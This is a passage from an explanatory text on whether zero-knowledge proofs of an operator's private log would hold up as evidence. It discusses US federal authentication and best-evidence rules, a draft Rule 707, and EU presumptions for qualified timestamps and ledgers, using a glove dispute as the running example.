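No court appears to have issued a reported decision on whether a zero-knowledge proof can stand in for a private log, but US federal rules have provisions that could apply. A party can authenticate the output of a computer process by showing that the process produces accurate results, and a qualified person can often do this with a written certificate instead of testifying. A similar provision covers copies of electronic data verified by a method such as comparing hashes. The six opened entries in the glove dispute fit that provision quite well.

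Authentication shows only that the evidence is what the party says it is. To rely on the compliance proof, the operator would probably need an expert to explain the circuit, the verification key and the possible errors. A draft Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would apply the reliability tests for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. Under that rule, an operator without an expert would have to show that the method was reliable and properly applied. Audits, and tests that feed the circuit false witnesses, would therefore also be useful in court.

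The opponent could also object that the operator is trying to prove what a document says without producing it. Federal rules normally require the original to prove a document's contents. They allow a summary of records too long to examine conveniently in court, but the other parties must be able to inspect the originals. A zero-knowledge proof resembles such a summary but is meant to keep the originals hidden. The parties can avoid the problem by agreeing in their contract that a valid proof of a listed predicate settles whether the predicate holds, and that any remaining dispute goes to an arbitrator who may inspect the log in confidence.

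In the EU, national law mostly governs how courts weigh evidence, but EU law gives extra weight to some digital records. Courts presume that a qualified electronic timestamp, issued by a provider under official supervision, shows the correct time and that the timestamped data hasn't changed since. Regulation 2024/1183 adds a presumption that the records in a qualified electronic ledger are intact and in the right order. An operator could use a qualified service to timestamp its commitments and proofs. If the client later claimed that the operator had rewritten the log after the gloves arrived, the client would have to rebut the presumption that the timestamped data hadn't changed. Neither presumption covers whether the entries were true when the operator made them.
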